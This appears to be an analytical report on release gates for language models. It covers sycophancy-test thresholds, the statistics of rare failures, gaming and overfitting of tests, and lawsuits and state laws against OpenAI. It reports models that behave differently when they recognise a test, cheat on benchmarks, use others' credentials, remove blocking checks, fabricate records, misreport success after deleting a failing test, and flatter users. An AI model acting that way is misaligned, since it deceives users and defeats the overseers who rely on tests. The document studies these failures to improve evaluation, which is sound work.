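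OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Futurism's *ChatGPT Users Are Crashing Out Because OpenAI Is Retiring the Model* quotes the company as saying that users' preference for the model's "conversational style and warmth" had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. By then, lawsuits had blamed such agreeable answers for reinforcing delusions, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Again, Stirring Backlash From Loyal ChatGPT Users* (2026). Eight months later, some users were still campaigning to save it, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). One supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the trained model so people could keep it without the company's help.

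The protests don't show that most users preferred GPT-4o, since people who lose something they love are much more likely to complain than people who are content. Early faults also made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", in Altman's words, and some of the complaints were about short answers. But the users weren't simply wrong, because a model can become less flattering and also less pleasant to talk to.

A company can handle part of this disagreement by measuring warmth and flattery separately. The woman whose dog has died should get sympathy, and the man with the knitted phone covers should get a frank opinion, perhaps put kindly. The company would then set an upper limit for flattery and an acceptable range for warmth, so an update could fail for being too cold or too effusive.

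OpenAI now lets users choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust the chatbot's warmth, so one range of warmth no longer has to suit everybody. But the company would have to test each setting, because an update might pass in the default style and still flatter users excessively in the friendly one.

### Rare but severe answers

An average can stay the same while the worst answers become more common. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers from an old version, 900 get a sycophancy score of 1 and 100 get a 3. Out of 1,000 from the new version, 950 get a 1 and 50 get a 5. Both versions average 1.2, but only the new one gives answers as bad as the one about Blellow.

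In Keough's audit, 246 responses (2.8%) to prompts meant to elicit flattery scored at least 4. A test with 300 such prompts would produce about eight responses that severe. If an update doubled the rate, the test would produce about 17, but a comparison of the two versions would still miss the increase about 60% of the time.

Dangerous answers are presumably much rarer in ordinary conversation. If one answer in 10,000 persuades somebody to do something disastrous, a test with 500 ordinary prompts has a 95% chance of producing no such answer. If n independent prompts produce no failures, the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with that confidence, it would need about 30,000 prompts with no failures.

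People can't read that many answers before every launch, but a model judge can screen them. If 100,000 answers include 100 dangerous ones, and the judge has the same error rates as before, it will flag 85 of the dangerous answers and 4,995 harmless ones. People then have to read about 5,100 answers, which is tedious but feasible for a large company that wants a separate limit on dangerous answers.

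### Choosing the limit

If a company can estimate the harm from a behavior, it can base the threshold on how much harm it will tolerate. Suppose users have ten million conversations a week about their medication, and the company will accept at most 1,000 additional dangerous answers a week, or one in 10,000 conversations. If its test prompts are 100 times as likely as real conversations to produce such an answer, the rate of dangerous answers on the test can rise by at most one percentage point.

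That factor of 100 is the weak part of the calculation. A company could estimate it by replaying past conversations, as OpenAI did, but OpenAI's typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. An error that large could mean 1,500 dangerous answers a week instead of 1,000, so a careful company would set the limit at about 0.7 points. The method hardly works for ordinary flattery, because nobody has measured its harm.

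A company can also base the limit on the versions it has already accepted. If five of them flattered users in 7.5%, 8.0%, 8.2%, 8.8% and 9.0% of conversations, the average is 8.3% and the standard deviation is 0.6 points. A limit two standard deviations above the average would be 9.5%. This is easy to calculate, but it assumes that the company was right to accept those versions. If Google had applied the same rule to the three Gemini generations in Keough's audit, the limit would have been almost 3.0, and a new model as sycophantic as generation 2.5 would have passed.

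A company can also set a threshold by weighing the harm of a false alarm, which delays a harmless update, against the harm of a miss, which releases a harmful one. Suppose one update in ten truly raises flattery by three points, the rest don't change it, and the test's standard error is one point. A false alarm delays an update by a week, and the company considers a miss 20 times as bad. The table shows the expected results for 100 updates if the company blocks those whose measured rise exceeds a given cut-off.

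| Cut-off for the measured rise | Harmless updates blocked | Harmful updates released | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 45 | 0.01 | 45 |
| 1 point | 14 | 0.2 | 19 |
| 1.2 points | 10 | 0.4 | 18 |
| 2 points | 2 | 1.6 | 34 |
| 3 points | 0.1 | 5 | 100 |

The cheapest cut-off has a formula:

cut-off = d/2 + (s²/d) × ln[(1 − π) × F / (π × M)]

Here d is the rise that a harmful update causes, s is the standard error, π is the share of updates that are harmful, and F and M are the losses from a false alarm and a miss. With these numbers, the cut-off is 1.5 + (1/3) × ln(0.45), or about 1.2 points.

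People at the company may disagree strongly about how bad a miss is, but this changes the best cut-off less than one might expect. The best cut-off is 1.7 points if a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.7 points if it is 100 times as bad.

Finally, a company can compare each candidate with the best version so far. On Keough's scale, a rule that allowed scores up to 0.2 points above the best generation's would have blocked generation 2.5 and passed generation 3.0, which scored 0.74 and 0.11 points above generation 2.0, the best generation. For flattery, this is probably the easiest rule to defend, because it needs no estimate of harm and a bad release can't loosen it. But part of the best version's lead may be luck, so the company should test that version again on new prompts before using it as the standard. The company also needs to set a minimum for warmth, because otherwise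 its coldest model could become the standard.

### A published gate

Few organizations publish a complete gate for a language model application. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) describes one that combines a weighted score with a hard limit. The score averages up to six measures, such as task completion rate, faithfulness to sources, and running costs. The weights depend on the company's priorities. For example, policy compliance counts for 25% if the company puts risk first and 15% if it puts speed first.

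A customer-support assistant that broke the policy on every ticket, and therefore completed none of them properly, could still score 0.61 out of 1 under the speed-first weights if it was perfect on everything else. So an application that fails the separate policy check can't pass, whatever its score. The policy in the tests included a ban on asking customers for passwords.

The score also averages only the measures present in a run. The report lists any that are missing, but their absence doesn't lower the score. Under a rule like that, a company with no sycophancy test would lose no points for lacking one.

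To test the gate, Maiorano deliberately damaged the assistant's instructions and ran each damaged version on about 60 tickets. Removing key safety constraints cut policy compliance from 97% to zero on customer-support tickets and from 93% to zero on IT tickets. A subtler change biased how the assistant sorted tickets. On customer-support tickets, this change raised the share sorted correctly from 28% to 35% but cut compliance from 97% to 88%. The gate blocked all four damaged versions.

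These results are weaker evidence for the gate than they look. On the IT tickets, the subtler change reduced compliance by only about two points, or roughly one ticket. Maiorano doesn't give the numerical cut-offs, so a reader can't tell whether the gate detected real damage or random variation. The paper also reports no tests of harmless changes, which would have shown how often the gate blocks a good version. It gives no gate result for an ordinary revision of the instructions, which reduced compliance by about eight points on both kinds of ticket.

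Maiorano's companion paper, *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, does print its thresholds, for a marketing assistant that a company was using internally.

| Measure | Threshold | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | At least 80% | Earlier builds managed 92–95% |
| Context kept during research conversations | At least 90% | Users notice lost context and can't easily restore it |
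| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | Almost no tolerance, with some room for borderline cases |
| Answers with sources, where needed | At least 80% | Earlier builds managed 88–95% |
| Time within which 95% of answers arrive | Under 15 seconds | Internal testers gave up on slower answers |

Over four weeks, the gate rejected two of 38 runs, both because only half of the answers that needed sources had them. Without the 80% threshold on sources, it would have passed both. But in every other run at least 86% of these answers had sources, so any threshold from just above 50% to 86% would have rejected the same two. The study is therefore much stronger evidence for testing whether answers have sources than for setting the threshold at 80%.

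The gate also agreed poorly with a model judge on a sample of 60 cases (kappa 0.13). Maiorano explains that the gate caught slow answers and misrouted requests, which the judge couldn't detect from the text, while the judge caught poor content that the gate missed.

### Making an expert veto repeatable

A company that collects its testers' impressions of a model the same way every time can give those impressions more weight than OpenAI did in April 2025.

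A blind comparison is a good start. Testers see answers from the old and new versions side by side, in random order and without labels. This prevents them from favoring the new model just because colleagues worked hard on it. Some pairs should contain two answers from the old version, to show how often testers report a difference that isn't there.

The testers should answer the same questions for every candidate, such as "Which reply flatters the user more?" and "Which reply would you want a friend to receive?" The second question matters because people may enjoy praise they wouldn't want a friend to rely on. Since Keough's raters agreed much more on whether an answer was sycophantic than on how sycophantic it was, asking testers to choose between two answers will probably work better than asking them to score each from 1 to 5.

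The company can then set a rule in advance. Suppose ten testers work separately, and each decides which version flatters more overall. If the versions are equally flattering, at least eight testers will pick the new one about 5% of the time, and at least nine about 1% of the time. The company might hold the launch if eight or more pick the new version. It should also let a single tester request a hold over a serious fault, because the vote may not reflect a fault that only one person noticed.

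Anyone who asks to hold a launch should write down the reason, with an example conversation and a prediction that later evidence could prove wrong. Engineers can test within days a prediction like "It will praise bad business plans more often than the current version," whereas "The tone feels off" is hard to check. An executive who overrules the testers should have to write a prediction too.

Over time, the company can count how often the testers were right. Suppose they warn about six of 20 updates, and later evidence confirms four of the warnings. One of the other 14 updates turns out to have a serious fault. The testers have then caught four of five bad updates and raised two false alarms. The company has to count the false alarms as well as the catches, because testers who objected to every update would never miss a fault.

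Twenty updates are too few for a precise estimate. The company also can't see how users would have reacted to a model it blocks and never releases. It can partly solve this by turning each warning into a test and running it on both versions, whether or not the launch goes ahead.

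## Gaming and overfitting of release tests

A flattery test may work well at first but become much less informative once every launch depends on it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle from economics that a measure becomes less reliable when it is used as a target. Even if nobody cheats, a company may release whichever candidate scored best by chance, its engineers may train away only the faults the test counts, or the model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

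### Choosing the luckiest candidate

Suppose engineers build 20 candidates that all flatter users in 12% of conversations, and the limit is 10%. None of them should pass. If each candidate answers its own 500 randomly chosen prompts, the standard error of its score is 1.45 points. The lowest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard errors below the true rate:

12 − 1.87 × 1.45 ≈ 9.3%

One candidate alone would pass by luck about 9% of the time. With 20 candidates, at least one passes about 86% of the time.

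Non-inferiority tests are harder to pass by luck, but they have the same weakness. An update that increases flattery by the full margin passes 2.5% of the time, so if a team tests 20 such updates, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The team can correct for this by dividing the 2.5% by 20. In the earlier example with a two-point margin, that raises the number of prompts per version from 4,730 to about 8,340. Retesting only the winner on new prompts usually takes fewer prompts overall. The candidate that scored 9.3% would then score about 12% on average and fail roughly nine times out of ten.

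Companies do select models this way. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. The organization behind the ranking disputed parts of the study. OpenAI chose its April 2025 update in a similar way, so that model's test scores were probably a little too high as well.

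### Reusing the same prompts

If all 20 candidates answer the same 500 prompts, an easy set raises all their scores, so the differences between those scores depend less on luck. But a team that keeps using one set will gradually fit its models to those prompts, even if it never reads them.

Suppose someone fills in 100 answer sheets at random for 500 true-or-false questions. She keeps the 50 or so sheets that score above half, and answers each question the way most of those sheets do. Her combined sheet will score about 60% on these questions and 50% on new ones. Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015), a paper on machine learning competitions, describes this kind of attack. Engineers who keep every adjustment that improved the last score do something similar, though less efficiently. Statisticians call the result adaptive overfitting.

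Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy in *The reusable holdout* (2015). The team works with an open set of prompts, while a second set, the holdout, stays hidden. Software scores each candidate on both. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, it reports only the open score, so the team learns almost nothing about the hidden prompts. Otherwise, it reports the hidden score with random noise added. The software also adds a little noise to the threshold so that the team can't use it to infer the hidden score.

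With a threshold of one percentage point, a candidate that flatters on 7% of the open prompts and 7.4% of the hidden ones would usually get a reported score of 7%. If it flattered on 11% of the hidden prompts instead, the team might see 11.2% and would know that its work on the open prompts had not carried over to the hidden ones.

Each time the software reveals a hidden score, it uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the company has to write new hidden prompts. The hidden set also has to be larger than an ordinary test set because of the noise.

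Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set step, and then rounds it. For example, if the best error rate so far is 10% and the step is one point, the Ladder reports 10% for a candidate at 9.6% and 9% for one at 8.8%. It therefore rarely reveals random improvements, but it also hides most small real ones. Its accuracy guarantee is weak for small tests because the possible error shrinks only with about the cube root of the number of prompts, so halving the error takes roughly eight times as many prompts.

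The Ladder suits a competition better than a launch gate because it gives the same result for a candidate at 10.2% as for one at 25%, and a release team needs to tell them apart. A company with only a few launches a year might do better to keep a fresh set of prompts for each final test, if it has the resources to write them.

Adaptive overfitting may also be less common than these worst cases suggest. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Models scored up to 15 points lower on the new images, but the models that did best on the old images mostly still did best. Harder images would explain that pattern better than overfitting would. But both benchmarks had at least 10,000 test images, and a team can overfit a 500-prompt test much more easily.

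### Training toward the test

Hidden prompts don't help much if engineers remove only what the test counts. Suppose a test counts words such as "visionary" and "genius", and training eliminates them. A man who wants to leave his job to sell knitted phone covers now gets a calm, businesslike schedule for leaving. The score improves, although the model still accepts his claim that the business can't fail.

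How much this matters depends on whether the different kinds of sycophancy rise and fall together. Measurements by Yang and colleagues suggest they often don't. Besides SycEval and ELEPHANT, the team ran an older test in which a user describes his background and beliefs, then asks which of two opinions the model supports. The score is how often the model takes the user's side. The table shows how each score changed from the end of supervised fine-tuning to the final model.

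| Model | Gives up right answers (SycEval) | Takes the user's side on opinions | Flatters in advice (ELEPHANT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 53.4% → 42.6% | 91.8% → 91.7% | 76.6% → 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 | 60.5% → 67.9% | 79.6% → 93.5% | 83.9% → 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 | 50.9% → 45.7% | 84.8% → 93.5% | 74.5% → 74.0% |

A company that tested Tülu 3 only with SycEval would have recorded an improvement of about five points, even though the model's agreement with users' opinions rose by almost nine points. But Yang and colleagues compared stages of ordinary training and did not try to fix one kind of sycophancy and then look for changes in the others.

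Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) came closer to such an experiment in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. By adjusting a model's internal activity directly, they could increase or reduce its praise separately from its tendency to agree with false claims. Training is less precise, so training a model to praise less might still reduce false agreement somewhat, but it would be unwise to assume so without testing both.

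Fixes for deception have carried over better, at least in reported results. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that it had trained o3 and the smaller o4-mini to read and reason about written rules against scheming before acting. Across a varied set of tests, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained. OpenAI also warned that the models might have become better at recognizing tests, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

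### When a model recognizes the test

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen (Apollo Research) and Nitishinskaya (OpenAI) use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how somebody grades or monitors a task, rather than about the task itself. For example, a coding agent might reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its program.

A post on OpenAI's research blog traces o3's habit of writing that it is in an alignment test to a stage of training meant only to make the model more capable. During that stage, the share of alignment-test runs in which o3 did this rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. So a model can start checking for release tests even if the company keeps them entirely out of training.

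Later safety training did not reliably remove metagaming. In a test with an impossible programming task, it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of runs. In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and bad behavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model in the second test had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had merely stopped writing down its thoughts about the test, but under a launch gate the result would count as a great success. Training directly against such thoughts could make the two explanations even harder to tell apart, because the model may learn to hide them.

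Later models seem to recognize tests more often. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra". He suspects the newer model held back on some biology tests, whose results varied between outside evaluators. That is possible, but the evaluators also used different tests, which could explain the variation.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of conversations, the model apparently treated the situation as a test in a way that affected a real choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. According to cheema, these rates don't establish whether the model behaved better or worse as a result,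 or by how much.

Developers can run a test with and without telling the model that it is being tested, and compare its behavior. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

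Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than other models across peralice's whole benchmark, but it seemed to lie and exaggerate its achievements about as much as Opus 5.5. In some runs, it claimed to have used numbers slightly different from those in its code. The claims were so convincing that peralice at first blamed the automatic grader. If this result holds up, a release gate based only on the rate of cheating would have missed the lying. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

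### Worse in the test than in real use

OpenAI has found a case of a model behaving worse in a test than in real use, the opposite of what people usually worry about. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in comparable situations in real use.

All six models did worse in the test than in real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The real cases came from anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

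The models' behavior seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they recognized that they were being tested. They respected warnings 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they were supposed to, but 22.8% of the time when they thought the point was to resist malicious instructions planted in their materials. In the second case, they presumably mistook the warning for one of those instructions.

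Hsu and Arnesen checked this by changing what they told the models. Saying only that the agent was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered it. This is fairly strong evidence that the guesses affect behavior in the test. It is weaker evidence that the guesses explain the whole gap, since the tests only approximately matched real cases and the study covered just six models.

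A gate that ignores this could block a model that respects warnings in actual use, or credit an update with an improvement that users will never see. Suppose the old version correctly guesses the test's objective in 50% of its runs and the new one in 80%, and both otherwise behave at the rates above. The score rises from about 42% to about 54% only because the new version is better at guessing what the test is for.

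OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on December 3, 2026, draws on this study. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of the post, *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, fixed tests are useful for comparing generations of models, finding regressions and checking whether a fix worked. But they cover only known risks in selected settings, and models can recognize their patterns. A good score on a fixed test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in an unfamiliar situation.

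A test that seemed realistic to one generation of models can also look artificial to the next. According to Infobae, OpenAI says stronger models more easily notice inconsistent replies from tools, made-up data and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular behavior. The old and new versions may then respond to the same prompts as if they were in different situations, which undermines the comparison that a relative limit depends on.

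### Pressure on people

Even a sound test can fail if testers rush it. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of the original GPT-4o into one week to meet its May launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Outside testers can also be short of time, as Apollo Research was with GPT-6 Astra.

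Retesting a bad update until it passes has the same problem as testing many candidates, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. A company can guard against this by recording every run, including abandoned ones, and deciding beforehand how many attempts a candidate gets.

Redefining a measure is harder to judge, because tests do need corrections. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month that it had to start meeting that standard. But OpenAI's September 2026 change to its test of agents that get around refusals made an older model look worse. A reviewer can't tell from the timing alone whether a company changed a measure to make it more accurate or easier to meet. The reviewer can judge better if the company tests the old and new models under both the old and new definitions and publishes all four results.

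### Hidden prompts and realistic tests

Companies can limit overfitting by keeping their test prompts secret and replacing some of them for each launch. They can also measure overfitting by comparing results on the old and new prompts. Suppose a candidate model flatters users on 8% of 2,000 old prompts and 11% of 2,000 new ones. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, but the new prompts might be harder. The company can check this by running an earlier model on both sets. If that model scores about the same on each, the candidate has probably overfitted the old prompts.

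A model can recognize a test even if the test was kept secret, because an artificial scenario can look artificial to a model that has never seen it. More realistic tests should help. In its account of its long-running internal model, OpenAI wrote that an evaluation should match the kinds of tasks the model gets in use and how long they last. Replaying real conversations is a good start, but according to Infobae, OpenAI warns that even a replay can look artificial if the simulated tools give inconsistent replies.

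OpenAI's tests built from real incidents can only draw on misconduct the company has caught. OpenAI warns in its metagaming post that training models until they pass such tests may favor models that misbehave only when they think nobody is watching. This worry is so far theoretical and isn't a good reason to ignore known failures, but it is a reason to keep some incidents out of training and use them only for the final check.

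Infobae reports that OpenAI's adversarial audits, in which automated agents use a lot of computing power to search for failures, have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records. The results depend on the auditors' methods and resources and don't show how often users will encounter the faults. A company could hold a launch because of a serious finding, but it shouldn't compare the number of findings with a percentage limit.

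### Outside testers and checks after launch

Outsiders have less reason to want a model to pass, but the company usually controls what they can examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work inside OpenAI, starting in early December 2026, to review the company's alignment tests. Transluce staff can read models' raw reasoning and transcripts of many earlier tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for confidential information to be removed from the report. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

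The agreement also has some protections. Transluce accepts no payment, will say which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, so the pilot falls short of the September promise.

Independent tests without special access can also disagree widely. Gray Swan, a startup that pays for its own public assessments, measured how often models exploited flaws in scoring instead of completing a task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports a rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. On the benchmark that peralice used, the same model cheated about 30% of the time. The tasks differ, so both figures could be right, but a 10% limit would block the model's launch based on the second test and not the first.

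A company can avoid some of these problems by checking what the model does after launch. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. The sessions came from a public collection and Transluce's own work, so the rate may not apply to other users.

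These checks can't protect the first people who receive an update, but a company can run them before everyone has it. With 8,600 sessions from each version, a company would nearly always detect a rise in such false reports from 2% to 3%. A large company could collect that many on the first day of a staged rollout. The company should also have people read some of the sessions, because a model judge that missed a fault before the launch will probably miss it again.

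## What attorneys general, courts and lawmakers have asked for

Outside reviewers such as Transluce can point out gaps in a company's tests, but they can't stop a launch. Since late 2025, US state officials have tried to hold AI companies responsible for releasing models that flatter and mislead people, and some have asked judges to block new models altogether.

### The letter of December 2025

On December 9, 2025, attorneys general from 42 US states and territories wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot answers. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and can sue companies that break its consumer laws. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and makers of chatbot companions. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter*, Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia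 and Massachusetts led the group. California did not sign, although 11 of the 13 companies have addresses there.

The attorneys general linked such answers to several deaths, poisonings and hospitalizations for psychosis. They defined a delusional output as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", which covers hallucination and deception as well as encouraging delusions. A wrong opening date for a bridge would count, as would a coding agent's false report that all tests passed.

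They asked the companies to commit to 16 changes by January 16, 2026. The table compares some of these with what OpenAI did when it released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025.

| Request | The April 2025 update |
|---|---|
| Test for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs before release | OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy |
| Publish the results before the rollout | OpenAI published little about the update |
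| Separate "revenue optimization" from safety decisions | Return visits had become an important measure |
| Name the executives responsible for releases | OpenAI didn't say who gave final approval |
| Recall a product if the company can't stem dangerous outputs | OpenAI restored the previous version within days |
| Notify users who received potentially harmful answers | OpenAI explained the fault in public blog posts |

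The attorneys general wanted the tests to "ensure" that models don't produce potentially harmful outputs of these kinds, which suggests they would object to the release of a model that had clearly failed. But they set no pass mark and didn't say outright that a failed test must stop a release.

The request about revenue can also be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, a company could comply by keeping the people responsible for growth out of the launch decision. On the broad reading, nobody could use expected revenue to justify a safety risk, which would rule out much of the weighing of benefits against risks that a hard limit is meant to prevent. Either reading would still let a company count user preference as a benefit, even when what users prefer is flattery.

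The attorneys general also wanted outside researchers to be free to test models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval. Transluce's later agreement with OpenAI falls well short of this.

The attorneys general warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be breaking state laws, though their letter was not a legal order. *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* (Friedman, 2025) reported that OpenAI was reviewing the letter, according to the company, and that Microsoft declined to comment. In June 2026, *OpenAI under investigation by coalition of US state attorneys general* (Ghaffary and Larson, 2026) reported that a group of states had demanded information from OpenAI on a wide range of topics. The company said it was cooperating.

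### Florida's request to stop new models

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier, who had signed the letter, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026. Prosecutors had reviewed the ChatGPT conversations of the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes Uthmeier's allegation that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT while "suppressing internal safety warnings". An OpenAI spokesperson has said that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime".

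The shooting took place a week before OpenAI began rolling out the flattering GPT-4o update, so blocking that update could not have prevented it. The lawsuit is about how OpenAI designs and sells ChatGPT in general. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* lists claims including negligence, defective design, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices.

On September 28, Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. He wants the judge to stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without "independent third-party guardrails and approval", and to bar it from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, misrepresenting its accuracy, or letting it prolong conversations to keep users engaged.

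The request for outside approval goes much further than a launch gate, because it covers development as well as release. But much of Uthmeier's evidence concerns models that escape control, such as the ones that broke into Hugging Face. He also quotes Altman's statement to the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. A reviewer who applied that standard might approve a model that flattered its users, as long as it was easy to control.

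The request about prolonging conversations is narrower, and a company could test for this behavior. Testers could count how often the chatbot tries to keep simulated users talking after they say goodbye. The Times reported that OpenAI's Model Behavior team had raised this problem before the April 2025 launch.

OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It said it wanted rules for the whole industry. OpenAI can end its own pause whenever it is satisfied, but under the injunction it would need somebody else's approval.

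OpenAI had tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to state court in September, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. Even if Uthmeier wins the injunction, it may not apply to OpenAI's work in California, because the Florida law he cites provides for orders that are "effective throughout the state". His request for it was apparently still undecided in late October, when Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* described it without mentioning a ruling.

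### Eight more states

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Five of them had signed the letter. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) summarizes their shared argument that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced their delusions, gave them dangerous medical advice and helped some plan attacks.

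Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, makes the most specific claim about sycophancy. RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026) quotes her as alleging "a trained tendency toward agreement that overwhelms existing safety guardrails". If she is right, a model might refuse a dangerous request at first and then give in when the user insists. A company could test for this much as SycEval tests whether models abandon correct answers.

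The states want penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works, especially for young users. They also want the courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Such an order would be a blocker, but like Florida's main request, it has little to do with flattery in ordinary conversations.

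No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true. OpenAI said that "no system can be perfect" and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. But the financial risk is substantial. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

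### Rushed testing as evidence

Dozens of private plaintiffs have also sued OpenAI, and some argue that it rushed its tests. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing of the original GPT-4o into one week to launch before a Google announcement. This is consistent with earlier *Washington Post* reporting on that launch. Georgetown Law cites a later *Financial Times* report, published two weeks before the flattering update, that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing.

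Plaintiffs still have to link the short testing period to the harm. Running the automated tests OpenAI had in April 2025 for another month would probably not have revealed the flattery. Expert testers might have found it if they had spent another month talking with the model, but that would have helped only if someone had acted on their concerns.

OpenAI also disputes that product liability law applies. In October 2026 it asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the Florida State University shooting, arguing partly that ChatGPT isn't a product and so can't be a defective one (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). In a 2025 case against Character Technologies, another federal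 judge in Florida had let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

If courts treat chatbots as products, comparisons between versions could become important evidence. In many states, a plaintiff who claims that a design is defective has to show that a safer one was feasible. An earlier version that scored better on the company's own sycophancy test would be good initial evidence of that. This gives the company a strong reason to hold back an update that fails the test, but also a reason not to run the test at all. The reason not to test is weakened by the fact that plaintiffs can also argue that failing to test for a known problem is negligent.

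### What the newer AI laws cover

The states rely mostly on general consumer law because the newer AI laws are mainly about catastrophes. California's SB 53 (2025) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, which excludes flattery that harms many people one at a time. The incident must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

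SB 53 requires a developer to report deception only if the model deceives the developer to get around controls or monitoring and so increases the risk of catastrophe. It doesn't cover an agent that lies to a customer about a repair. California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer breaks its own framework, but the law doesn't let the state block releases.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to SB 53. Even the earlier version would not have blocked a launch over sycophancy unless the sycophancy created such a risk.

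California's SB 243 (2025) prohibits operators from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless they have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. This works like a blocking rule, but the condition is having a protocol, so operators don't have to show that an updated model follows it as well as the old one did.

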